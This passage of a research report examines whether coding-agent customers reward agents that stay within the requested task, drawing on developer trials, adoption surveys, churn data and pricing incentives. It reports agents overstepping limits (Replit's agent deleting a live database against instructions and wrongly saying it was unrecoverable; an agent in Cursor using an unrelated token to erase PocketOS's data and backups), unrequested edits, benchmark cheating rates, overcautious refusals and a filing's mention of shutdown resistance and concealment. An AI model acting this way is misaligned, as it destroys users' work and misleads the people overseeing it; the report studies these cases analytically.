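In METR's trial, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Developers had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. In an earlier trial, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024) found that AI reduced the time 96 Google engineers spent on a set task by about 21%, though the confidence interval was wide. METR's developers were working on code they knew very well, so AI had less to add. Both trials used models that are now long out of date.

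### How much of the slowdown came from overreach

Developers in METR's trial accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to clean it up. In screen recordings of 44 tasks, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output.

That 9% gives a rough limit on how much review time restraint could have saved. A task that took 100 minutes without AI would take about 119 minutes with it, including about 11 for reviewing and cleaning its output. If restraint had eliminated all 11, the task would still have taken about 108 minutes. The real saving would be smaller, because developers also have to review the changes they asked for. However, the 9% excludes debugging time, some of which may also have been due to unrequested changes.

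Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Overreach isn't one of the 21, but developers mentioned it when commenting on one of the five, large and complex projects. One developer complained that the AI made "weird changes" elsewhere in the code, which took time to find and undo. Another reported that the AI "started editing random other parts of the file". METR didn't count these episodes, so the trial can't show how common they were. Another developer said the AI didn't know that a line had to stay for compatibility with older versions. More caution alone wouldn't fix that, because nobody had told the AI about that requirement.

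Developers in the trial also sometimes chose to do more when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work, although a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in six. One developer said that some changes were too tedious to make without AI. Developers who reported that their tasks grew in this way were slowed down less than the others. A developer's decision to take on a bigger job isn't overreach, but it suggests that developers welcome some extras once they take less effort.

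### The follow-up and the developers who refused

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including 10 from the first trial. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. METR published the results in February 2026.

| Trial and group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
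| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither result shows on its own that AI saved time. METR thinks it probably did, and that the figures understate the gain. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

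A trial could understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 4% of the time on six of them and 50% on the other four. If the developer submits only the first six, the trial measures a saving of 4%, but the average across all ten is about 22%.

A reanalysis gives this explanation some support. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted large time savings, the kind they tended to withhold. Even 12% is modest, though the withheld tasks may have gained more than the submitted ones.

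METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running and then found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially but that this kind of trial has become unreliable.

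The refusals are evidence of strong demand for AI. One developer compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. But the only alternative METR offered was no AI, so the refusals don't show whether these developers would prefer a more restrained agent. The refusals do suggest that any overreach the developers had experienced wasn't bad enough to make them want to work without agents.

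METR has since piloted a design in which nobody has to give up AI, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times. The pilot compares models of different ability, so it isn't evidence about restraint, but the same design could compare a restrained agent with an ordinary one.

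### Experiments that vary an assistant's initiative

A few experiments varied how much an assistant does without being asked. *Need Help?* (2024) compared an ordinary chat assistant with three proactive versions that made suggestions. With the proactive versions, the share of test cases that participants' code passed was 12.1%, 18% and 11.6% higher. The differences between the three versions are too uncertain to rank them. Participants could ignore the suggestions, so these results are evidence that an agent can offer useful extras without overreaching.

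Unrequested help can also interrupt people. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and Lazaro, 2025), 18 people tried three versions of an assistant. One responded only to prompts, another could also start helping on its own, and the third was equally proactive but showed where it was working and on what. Both proactive versions made people more efficient than prompting alone but also disrupted their work, though the version that showed its activity did so less. A seller could therefore make a proactive agent less disruptive by changing the interface, without reducing how much the agent does.

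These were short experiments with prototypes. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) describes a five-day study in which professional developers used a proactive assistant in their normal work. The study was designed partly because earlier experiments couldn't show how people respond to interruptions under real time pressure.

Results differed more in a trial that compared tools with a larger gap in autonomy. In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) asked 20 students to work with both GitHub Copilot, which then mostly suggested code for the user to accept, and OpenHands, a more autonomous agent. Each student had 40 minutes with each tool, in random order, and used both for the same type of task, such as fixing bugs or adding features in existing projects.

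Participants solved 60% of tasks correctly with OpenHands and 25% with Copilot. For correct solutions, they spent an average of 12.5 minutes of their own time with OpenHands and 25.1 minutes with Copilot. Including the agent's working time, OpenHands took 27.9 minutes, so it mainly freed people to do something else. Based on the success rates, these times come from only about 12 correct solutions with OpenHands and 5 with Copilot.

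Many participants also noticed or complained that OpenHands did more than necessary. One had not expected "10 files to be created with more than 1000 lines each" and asked it whether the code could have been simpler. Another wrote that the agent did not "have a good control on when to stop". Participants solved more tasks with OpenHands but were not clearly more satisfied with it, and many would still have preferred Copilot.

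Overreach may have contributed to that preference, but so may familiarity, since all the participants already used Copilot regularly and none had used an agent before. Participants also found OpenHands slower to respond and its changes harder to understand. Three of the four researchers worked at All Hands AI, the company that develops OpenHands, so they had no commercial reason to exaggerate the complaints.

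The study doesn't show that users must accept overreach to get the benefits of autonomy. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the saved effort to the agent setting up the software environment, running the code and fixing errors. A restrained agent would also do these things, because they were part of completing the task. Creating ten long files when a simpler solution would work is a separate behaviour, and a seller could try to train the agent to avoid it without making the agent less autonomous.

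### Agents that ask before acting

In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent misunderstandings by building an agent that asks yes-or-no questions about a feature before writing it. In their example, a developer wants to control who can see which details of papers submitted to a conference. The agent asks whether to hide reviewers' names from authors, which reminds the developer to hide authors' names from reviewers as well. The agent saves each decision in a list that the developer can edit, and writes tests to check that the code follows the decisions.

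Fourteen programmers used both Aporia and an ordinary planning agent to add features to an existing project. With Aporia, their understanding of the program matched the code more closely. That should help with overreach that starts from a misunderstanding, which was common in the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied. But Aporia also added a decision list and tests, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of asking questions. It also didn't test whether the agent would leave unrelated code alone.

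Answering an agent's questions takes up the developer's time. Kasibatla and colleagues found in early versions that showing too many questions at once overwhelmed people and showing too few left them waiting, so they settled on five at a time. *CONTRA* (2026) notes that agents may ask questions that the developer has already answered or that are irrelevant to the task. It presents a plugin for Claude Code that tries to ask only when the answer would change how the program behaves.

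*SWE-Clar* (2026) tests whether agents can get missing requirements from a client before building new software. It uses 100 tasks and an AI model that plays the client, which makes it easy to compare many agents. Such a test can measure whether a question improved the software, but not whether a developer would have found it worth the interruption, because a simulated client has no other work.

### A trial that would test restraint

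No known trial randomly assigns developers or tasks to more and less restrained versions of the same coding agent. The experiments on initiative changed the interface, the number of questions or the whole product. A direct test would keep the model, harness and permission settings the same, but tell one version to make only the requested changes.

Developers would first describe each task, list anything the agent must leave alone, and forecast how long it would take. A computer would then randomly assign the task to one of two versions of the agent, labelled A and B. Both versions use AI, so developers would have little reason to refuse to take part or to hold back their best tasks.

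The researchers would also have to check that the rule worked. Zhu and colleagues found that a similar instruction removed only about a third of the excess editing on average. If versions A and B produced nearly the same diffs, the researchers would learn little about the value of restraint from a trial that found no time saving. They would then need a model trained to make smaller edits.

The main measure would be the total time people actively spend on the task, including:

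- writing prompts and answering the agent's questions
- reviewing, testing and cleaning up the code
- asking for useful extras that the restrained version left out
- the time a colleague spends reviewing the pull request.

A trial that times only the developer could miss important extra work for the colleague who reviews the code. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted coding AI at different times. After firms adopted agents, developers produced more code, but reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. The study wasn't a randomised trial and didn't measure overreach, but it shows why trials should also measure the time spent on review and revision after the developer submits the code.

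A trial should count a task as finished only once a reviewer has accepted the work, not when the tests pass. According to METR's *Notas de investigación*, the Spanish edition of its list of research notes, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of recent agents' patches that passed the tests on SWE-bench Verified.

For about the next three months, the researchers would record the hours people spent repairing or removing code from each version. Hours are a better measure than deleted lines, since deleting one large, useless file can take seconds. Reviewers who don't know which version produced the code could judge whether each repair was due to an unrequested change.

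The researchers could estimate the effect with the same type of model that METR used in its first trial:

log T = α + βR + δ log F + ε

T is the total time, F is the developer's forecast, and R is 1 for the restrained version and 0 for the ordinary one. ε covers everything else that makes one task take longer than another. Including F makes the comparison more precise because it accounts for expected differences in task length. The percentage change in total time due to restraint is e^β − 1, so a β of −0.05 would mean that restraint reduces total time by about 5%.

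Detecting a saving that small would take a large trial. If task times varied as much as in METR's first trial, researchers would need about 1,100 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% saving, and about 4,600 for a 5% saving. At two hours per task and $150 an hour, 4,600 tasks would cost about $1.4 million in pay, which is a lot for an academic group. The company that sells the agent could run the trial more cheaply by giving the two versions to willing customers who already use it for work.

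Even 4,600 tasks would be too few to measure the rate of hard-to-reverse damage. Such damage occurred in about one in 1,870 sessions in Tang and colleagues' logs, and at that rate the whole trial would probably include only two or three cases.

Assigning versions by task could also understate the benefit of restraint. Developers who don't know which version is running have to read every diff carefully, but after months of using only the restrained agent, they might learn to check less. A second trial could give each developer one version for several weeks, although METR warns that assigning versions by developer instead of by task makes it harder to detect a difference.

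At the end, developers would use both versions for a month and then choose one to keep. The researchers could also vary the price to see how many would choose the restrained version when it cost more. Comparing these choices with the measured times would show whether developers chose the version that saved them time.

### Felt and measured speed

There is good reason to doubt that developers would notice if AI slowed them down. In METR's first trial, a task that took 100 minutes without AI would have taken about 119 with it, but the developers' estimates imply that they thought it took about 80. Their forecasts of which tasks would take longer were fairly accurate, so they weren't simply bad at judging time. But they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long the alternative would have taken.

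Later self-reports may also be too high. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. One explanation is that people use AI for jobs that are quick but not very important, such as building an interactive dashboard that a project doesn't need. METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

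Developers who don't notice a 19% slowdown probably won't notice the time they save when an agent stays within the requested task. A 5% saving on a two-hour task, for example, is six minutes. If buyers rely on their impressions, a seller can't expect savings of a few minutes per task to win customers on their own.

Buyers could still favor agents that stay within the task if those agents make the work more pleasant. After METR's first trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, although AI had slowed the group down on average. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which is a benefit even if it doesn't save time. Finding and undoing an unrequested edit is annoying, and a developer may remember the annoyance longer than the time it took, so buyers might pay more to avoid such edits than the lost time alone would justify.

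Developers may also get a better impression of an agent that does more than they asked. If they ask for one fix and also get new checks and a longer explanation, they may feel that the agent has done more work. Cleaning up the result can feel like ordinary programming, so they may not blame the agent for the extra time. The study by Chen and colleagues offers mixed evidence for this, since participants complained about unnecessary files but also found that the agent greatly reduced their mental effort.

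The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI access for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because an AI model had estimated the salaries and some people named sums above their estimated wage. It suggests that future surveys take away some respondents' AI access for a month so that their answers have consequences.

Companies have better information than individual developers. Chen and Stratton used data from an analytics firm whose records include code reviews and revisions. A company with similar records could give different agents to two comparable teams and check which agent led to less review and rework. If large customers did this, sellers could profit from time savings that developers never noticed.

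## Adoption, switching and cancellation by customers

Payments and cancellations show what customers value more reliably than survey answers do, although customers choose whole products and not restraint alone.

### Market shares in 2026

The best worldwide figures come from JetBrains Research's *AI Coding Agents* (2026), based on a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers. JetBrains sells competing tools, but its own products reached only about 9% in the results.

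| Tool | Used at work, January 2026 | Used at work, May–July 2026 | Had heard of it, May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18% | 39% | – |
| GitHub Copilot | – | 21% | 79% |
| Codex | 3% | 16% | 65% |
| Cursor | 18% | 12% | 75% |
| OpenCode | – | 7% | 42% |
| Google Antigravity | about 6% | 6% | 47% |

Copilot was at 29% a year earlier. Cursor lost users while becoming better known. In January, about 26% of developers who had heard of Cursor used it at work, and by midyear only 16% did. The survey doesn't follow the same people over time, but many developers had probably tried Cursor and stopped using it.

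Other ways of counting give very different shares. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) credits Claude Code with 77% of the agent-made commits and pull requests it could identify on public GitHub. The report counts different things for different agents, and an agent that opens needless pull requests would gain share on this measure. It also lists only 170 pull requests a week from Copilot's agent in late November, down 99% in four weeks. The drop seems more likely to reflect a change in how Copilot labels its work than a collapse in use.

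Market share also depends on how companies buy software. The investment firm a16z notes in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* that much of the AI adoption at the world's largest companies still happens through Microsoft or other established suppliers. A developer at such a company may use Copilot because it came with an existing contract, regardless of whether its code changes stay within the requested task.

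In January, JetBrains Research (2026) asked over 10,000 developers about their satisfaction with coding tools. According to VibecodedThis (2026), Claude Code had the best results, with 91% of users satisfied and a net promoter score of 54, which is the percentage of users who would strongly recommend a product minus the percentage who would be unlikely to. Neither number shows whether users liked the quality of the code, the speed or the size of the changes. JetBrains Research published no satisfaction scores with its mid-2026 figures. The nearest thing to a measure of loyalty in them is that 31% of all developers named Claude Code as the tool they used most, which is almost 80% of those who used it at work.

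### How many customers leave

Three published figures on how well AI companies keep their customers appear to contradict each other. *Anthropic's breakout month*, by the company credit card provider Ramp, tracks cancellations. *The AI Colander* (2026), by the investor Tomasz Tunguz, follows groups of customers who start using a model at the same time. *Anthropic*, by the research firm Sacra, reports a retention figure from the papers that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public.

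| Publisher | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp | US businesses that stop paying a vendor | About 4% a month, for both OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Tunguz | Customers still using a particular model in the fifth month | From under 10% to about 40% |
| Sacra, from Anthropic's filing | Spending by existing customers compared with their earlier spending | About 900% |

If Ramp's rate held steady, a vendor would still have about 82% of its customers after five months and 61% after a year. Tunguz's figures for models are far lower, perhaps partly because a customer who moves from one Anthropic model to the next is still Anthropic's customer. Tunguz also estimates that the leading model stays on top for only 41 days on average, which gives customers frequent reasons to switch.

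The 900% figure for net revenue retention measures spending, so it can be high even when many customers have left. Net revenue retention usually compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier. For example, if ten customers each paid $100 a month, and five then left while the other five each raised their spending to $1,800, the group's monthly spending would rise from $1,000 to $9,000. Net revenue retention would be 900% even though half the customers had left.

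Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its share sale, covers the whole company, not just Claude Code. Sacra calculates that customers who spent at least $100,000 in the previous year brought in 74% of revenue, and the five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A few large accounts could therefore determine the retention figure. Because most revenue comes from usage, an agent that does unrequested work could also raise that figure, as long as customers don't leave.

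### Cancelling, switching and using both

Few customers have to cancel one agent to try another. In January 2026, about 79% of the businesses that paid Anthropic through Ramp also paid OpenAI. The two companies had nearly the same cancellation rate, so Ramp concluded that Anthropic was not growing by taking OpenAI's customers.

Ramp was right that most of Anthropic's growth did not come from businesses leaving OpenAI, but the two companies' equal 4% loss rates don't rule out switching. OpenAI had more than twice as many customers, so the same rate meant more departures. Before the January count, 36.8% of businesses on Ramp paid OpenAI and 16.7% paid Anthropic, so a 4% loss would be about 1.5 percentage points for OpenAI and 0.7 for Anthropic. Anthropic still grew by 2.8 points, so it must have gained about 3.5 points' worth of new customers. Even if every business that left OpenAI went to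 Anthropic, those businesses would account for only about two fifths of the new customers.

By April, more businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic (34.4%) than OpenAI (32.3%). Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor and that 52% of businesses paying either company paid both. These percentages imply that about two thirds of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI, down from 79% in January. Anthropic may have been attracting more businesses that wanted only one supplier.

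Ramp's data is limited evidence about coding agents. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026) says the sample is more than 50,000 businesses, all in the United States. Ramp counts payments to a vendor, so its data would not show a cancellation if a company moved its programmers from Claude Code to Codex but kept Claude for its lawyers.

A developer who uses two coding agents can respond to overreach without cancelling either. If one agent keeps rewriting code nobody mentioned, the developer can give the next task to the other. A seller that charges by usage then loses revenue immediately, but its cancellation rate doesn't change.

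Switching seems easy enough to make this a real threat. Ramp says that changing AI models is much less trouble than changing the software a company uses for its accounts or customer records. But one developer who moved from Claude Code to Codex still had to rewrite the plugins and skills built for Claude, according to *Codex500万用户福利被怼“作秀”，Claude Code 吃掉近九成Token，OpenAI 抢用户败在“小气”上？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site Huxiu that collects comments from users.

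### Price and usage limits

Most of the reasons customers give for switching concern money. An early investor in Anthropic told Axios that companies were beginning to realize how much they spent on Claude (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). Axios also cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian, argues in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026) that Codex does the same tasks more cheaply.

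Companies can also save money without changing vendor. In Kharazian's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, businesses describe making a cheaper model the default for all their staff. The most advanced models' share of usage on Ramp fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45%. If these buyers will accept a less capable model to save money, they may resist paying extra for one that makes smaller changes.

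Individual developers usually complain about running out of allowance. A developer quoted by Huxiu had used Claude Code almost exclusively, but could exhaust a week's allowance within days on a $100-a-month plan. The developer thought Claude was better at understanding a goal and Codex was better at following instructions strictly, but gave usage limits as the main reason for switching. This is one of the few accounts in which a customer compares how closely two agents follow a request.

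Overreach may contribute to complaints about usage limits without anyone noticing. In one test described by Huxiu, Claude Code used about 235,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) to complete a task that took Codex about 72,000 with the same prompt, code and target. Claude Code may have read more files or checked its work more thoroughly, so the difference doesn't measure overreach. But unrequested work uses tokens. If it took up a fifth of a developer's allowance, removing it would let the developer complete 25% more tasks. A developer who cancelled after running out would probably blame the limit rather than the unrequested work.

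Bratton's *Anthropic’s Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models* reports that Claude Code kept its lead even though costs surged for Anthropic's customers after the company moved to charging by usage. Customers evidently valued something about Claude Code enough to pay more, but that may have been its ability to finish more tasks rather than its staying within the requested task.

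### Capability, reliability and trust

Customers also switch to whichever model performs best. Sacra describes companies that use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases change which model does a task best. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to model quality. Users disliked three successive versions of Opus, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Mowshowitz also mentions concerns about how long Anthropic retains data from its Fable model, and says customers may use less AI in the summer. With several possible causes in the same quarter, revenue figures can't show how much any single fault cost Anthropic.

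Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) describes outages, complaints about bugs in Opus 4.7, and developers' suspicions that Anthropic had secretly made Opus 4.6 worse. These complaints are about performance in general, though a drop in quality could include more overreach.

Anthropic's IPO filing warns investors that businesses might be put off by invented answers, changing usage limits and the retirement of models they have built their work around (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). A prospectus has to warn of anything that could seriously harm the business, so these warnings don't show what customers complain about most. Sacra notes that the filing also warns of models acting in unintended ways, including resisting shutdown or concealing information, so Anthropic evidently considers such behaviour a risk to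 its business as well as to the public.

Customers can leave for reasons unrelated to how well the agent works. According to Sacra, Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Ramp says customers have turned against both OpenAI and Anthropic over policy positions and changes to billing. In one such change, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their allowance in other companies' tools.

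### Refusals, overreach and excessive literalness

A seller can lose customers by making an agent too cautious as well as by letting it do too much. Refusals are the clearest example of excessive caution. Sacra says that stronger safeguards can limit where Anthropic's models can be used and delay releases. Anthropic offers a version of its Fable model with different safeguards to approved users in fields such as cybersecurity, so it apparently expects the standard version to be too restrictive for some paying customers. But refusing a task is different from staying within it, because a refusal leaves the task undone.

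The clearest case of overreach contributing to a cancellation is that of the podcaster Tolinski, who also disliked the quality of the web pages Codex produced. The developer quoted by Huxiu, by contrast, considered Codex the stricter of the two agents. Tolinski and the developer used Codex for different kinds of work and perhaps in different versions.

Complaints about overreach have not always stopped a product from growing. In early 2025, many developers complained that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had launched together with Claude Code, did much more than they asked. Over the eight months to January 2026, Claude Code's share of developers grew from roughly 3% to 18%, according to VibecodedThis. Anthropic had replaced the model by then, so developers may have tolerated the overreach, or they may have joined once there was less of it.

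Some developers had the opposite complaint about the replacement models, Claude 4, which they found too literal. Anthropic had trained them to follow instructions more precisely, and warned customers in its prompting guide that they might now have to ask for extras that earlier models had added unprompted. For example, a developer who asks for a sign-up form may expect it to reject invalid email addresses, and be annoyed at having to say so, since the form is unfinished without that check.

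Some developers use more than one agent and give each the work that suits it. One developer in Huxiu's article planned with Claude, had Codex write the code, and then returned to Claude to tidy it up. Among 100 very heavy users tracked by a service called CostHawk, 40% used more than one tool. An agent that follows instructions strictly can earn money from these customers even if they use it for only one stage of the work.

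### The Replit accident

Accidents might show how customers respond to overreach, because an accident makes overreach suddenly visible while the price and most of the product stay the same. In a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control changes only one thing. Two well-known accidents come close to this, but each changed more than one thing.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a network for software founders, was building an application with Replit's agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted the live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that the data could not be restored, though he later restored it.

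Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. The company also turned to restraints in the harness, the software around the model. It began separating test databases from live ones automatically and announced a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything.

Replit's sales kept growing. The company announced that its annualized revenue (recent monthly revenue projected over a year) had passed $100 million in June 2025 and reached $150 million in September. Lemkin also kept using the product. A year after the accident, Amplifying still ranked Replit's agent among the three most active on public GitHub, although its count includes Replit's automatic saves, which inflate the total.

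These figures rule out a mass departure, but not a substantial loss. If the accident had cost Replit 5% of its revenue, the September figure would otherwise have been about $158 million. Nobody outside the company could have detected the missing $8 million in a business growing that fast. Masad's quick response may also have reassured customers who would otherwise have left, and the publicity introduced Replit to people who had never heard of it.

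The result is still weak evidence against the prediction that novices react to accidents they hear about, since many of Replit's customers are novices. Any reaction to this accident was too small to interrupt the company's growth.

### The PocketOS accident

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, reported that an agent in Cursor had erased the production database its customers relied on. The agent was working in a test environment and had a problem with its login details. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The volume also held the backups. Railway later recovered the data and changed its system to delay such deletions.

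Cursor's share among developers fell from 18% in January to 12% in May–July, and the accident happened between the two surveys. But Cursor was already losing customers. Bratton dates the mass move from Cursor and Copilot to Claude Code to between late 2025 and early 2026. JetBrains Research found the largest drop in China, from 28% to 16%, and there is no obvious reason why an accident at an American company would matter most there.

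The agent in Cursor was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Code also used Anthropic's models, yet Claude Code's share more than doubled between the same two surveys, which suggests that developers did not blame the model. They may have blamed Cursor's harness, Railway's backups or Crane's handling of the token, or they may never have heard of the accident.

Companies lose less money from an agent's overreach when they share responsibility for it. A customer who loses data through an agent's overreach could stop using Cursor, Anthropic or Railway, but each company can blame the others. The customer can also keep using all three and store backups somewhere else. Separate backups cost far less than retraining a team on a new agent, and they protect against mistakes by any agent the customer might use.

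### Comparing restraint with market share

If the market strongly rewarded restraint, the agents that overstep least might have the most users. The table compares three sellers. The overreach rate is the average for the three models that Qu and colleagues ran in all four harnesses, and the cheating rate is Gray Swan's score for each seller's best-scoring model. Market shares come from JetBrains Research.

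| Seller | Overreach | Cheating | Share of developers at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 17.4% (Claude Code) | 4.1% | 39% (Claude Code) |
| OpenAI | 8.5% (Codex) | 0.8% | 16% (Codex) |
| Google | 11.2% (Gemini CLI) | 8.0% | 6% (Antigravity) |

Anthropic has the largest share and the highest rate of overreach, while Google has the smallest share and the highest rate of cheating. The overreach rates could suggest that customers don't mind overreach, or even like it, but the cheating rates suggest something different.

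A rank correlation makes the disagreement precise. It runs from −1, when two rankings are exactly opposite, to 1, when they are identical. The formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of sellers and d is the difference between a seller's two ranks. For overreach, ranking the most restrained seller first gives OpenAI, Google, Anthropic. Ranking by market share gives Anthropic, OpenAI, Google. The differences are −1 for OpenAI, −1 for Google and 2 for Anthropic, so Σd² is 6 and ρ is −0.5. Repeating the calculation with the cheating rates gives 0.5. Restraint therefore appears to hurt sales by one measure, while avoiding cheating appears to help them by exactly as much.

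Neither result means much with three sellers. Three sellers can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated rankings would match perfectly one time in six. With five sellers the chance would be one in 120, but the sellers would still differ in capability, price and distribution. A linear regression of market share on restraint and those three factors would have five coefficients, including the intercept, so with five sellers it would generally fit any set of market shares perfectly, whether or not restraint mattered.

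The measurements also cover different periods and products. Qu and colleagues tested older models with permission prompts switched off, while Gray Swan's scores are for models released after the JetBrains survey. Google's share is for Antigravity, but Qu and colleagues tested the Gemini CLI harness. No comparable overreach rates are available for Copilot and Cursor, which have larger shares than Antigravity.

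Changes in share are slightly more informative, because a product's distribution and reputation usually change more slowly than its model. Codex grew fastest proportionally in the first half of 2026, from 3% to 16%, and it overstepped about half as often as Claude Code in the tests, which is consistent with customers rewarding restraint. But the share of developers who had heard of Codex also rose from 27% to 65%, and OpenAI was offering heavy users temporarily higher allowances. Claude Code's share rose more over the same period, by 21 percentage points compared with 13 for Codex, despite its higher rate of overreach.

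### Whether overreach makes customers leave

No known source isolates overreach as a cause of customer churn. Ramp records who stopped paying but not why, and developers who explain their decisions online usually give several reasons.

An experiment could separate the causes, but it would have to be large. Suppose a seller gave a randomly chosen half of its customers a more restrained version of the same agent, and this cut monthly cancellations from 4% to 3.5%. The seller would need about 23,000 customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference in one month. If cancellations fell only to 3.8%, it would need almost 150,000 in each. Ramp's sample contains only about 17,000 businesses that pay Anthropic. Anthropic itself has about 40 million smaller customers, according to Sacra, so it could run the experiment even if only a small fraction of them use Claude Code.

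Cancellation may also be the wrong outcome to measure, because developers who have two agents can react to overreach by moving work to the other one within minutes, without cancelling. A seller could count the tasks these developers give its agent in the week after it makes an unrequested change, and compare that with the week after an equally serious ordinary mistake. An employer that pays for both agents could make the same comparison from its own records.

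## What sellers of coding agents charge for, train for and advertise

Sellers of coding agents have usage and billing records that outsiders lack, so their decisions are indirect evidence of what those records show. If staying within the requested task brought in money, sellers would probably charge for it, train for it or advertise it. But companies can misjudge their customers, and a new price or training target may reflect computing costs more than demand.

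### One unrequested edit under three contracts

Suppose a bug fix takes 500,000 tokens, and computing costs the seller $2 per million tokens. The agent also does a refactor that nobody requested, which doubles the total to a million tokens. The table shows the seller's profit on the task under three contracts, with invented prices.

| Contract | Fix alone | Fix and refactor |
|---|---|---|
| $4 per million tokens | $1 | $2 |
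| $100 a month, for a developer who requests 50 fixes | $1 | $0 |
| $2 per finished task | $1 | $0, or −$2 if the customer rejects the work |

A seller that charges by the token earns an extra $1 from the refactor, so it has a reason to prevent overreach only if customers react. If the customer would bring in $500 of future profit, the refactor stops being profitable once it raises the chance of losing that customer by more than 0.2 percentage points. Under the other two contracts, the seller itself pays for the refactor, so it has a reason to prevent overreach even if no customer notices.

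Flat prices also discourage useful work, however. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Who Pays for Thinking?*, model a company that rents computing by the hour and decides how many candidate answers to generate before returning one. If it charges by the token, generating more candidates changes its profit by

pΔH − rΔt

where ΔH is the number of extra tokens, p is the price of each, Δt is the extra computing time and r is the hourly rent. With a fixed price the first term disappears, so the company earns more by generating less. Feng and Stiller also measured bills and costs on 106 LiveCodeBench tasks. For all three models with known prices, the bill grew faster than the computing cost as the number of candidates rose.

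Suppose extra computation raises the chance of a correct answer by 5 percentage points, leaves the chance of a wrong one unchanged, and costs $1.50 in waiting and computing. In Feng and Stiller's model, it is worthwhile only if a correct answer is worth more than $30 ($1.50/0.05). An unwanted refactor doesn't raise the chance of a correct answer, so it is wasteful however much that answer is worth. But a seller who charges per token is paid for the refactor at the same rate as for a useful extra check, and a seller who charges a flat price has an incentive to avoid both.

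Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) likewise argue in *Teaming Up with AI* that current pricing can encourage wordiness when users pay by the token and cutting corners when they pay by subscription. They also argue that AI agents can be modelled as maximising what the user pays minus the cost of the work. As preliminary evidence for that model, they cite a decline in Claude Code's performance on complex engineering tasks. Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to letting the model decide how long to think and setting its default effort to a middle level. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen note that using fewer tokens raised Anthropic's profits. The changes also made answers faster, so profit was not necessarily the motive.

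Charging by the token also gives sellers an incentive to misreport the count. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* that if a model produces the word "Damascus" as two tokens, the seller could bill for four without changing the text, though they don't show that any company has overcharged. Charging by the character removes this incentive, according to the paper, but it wouldn't discourage over-editing, since the characters in 60 unneeded lines would still add to the bill.

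### Why nobody charges per finished task

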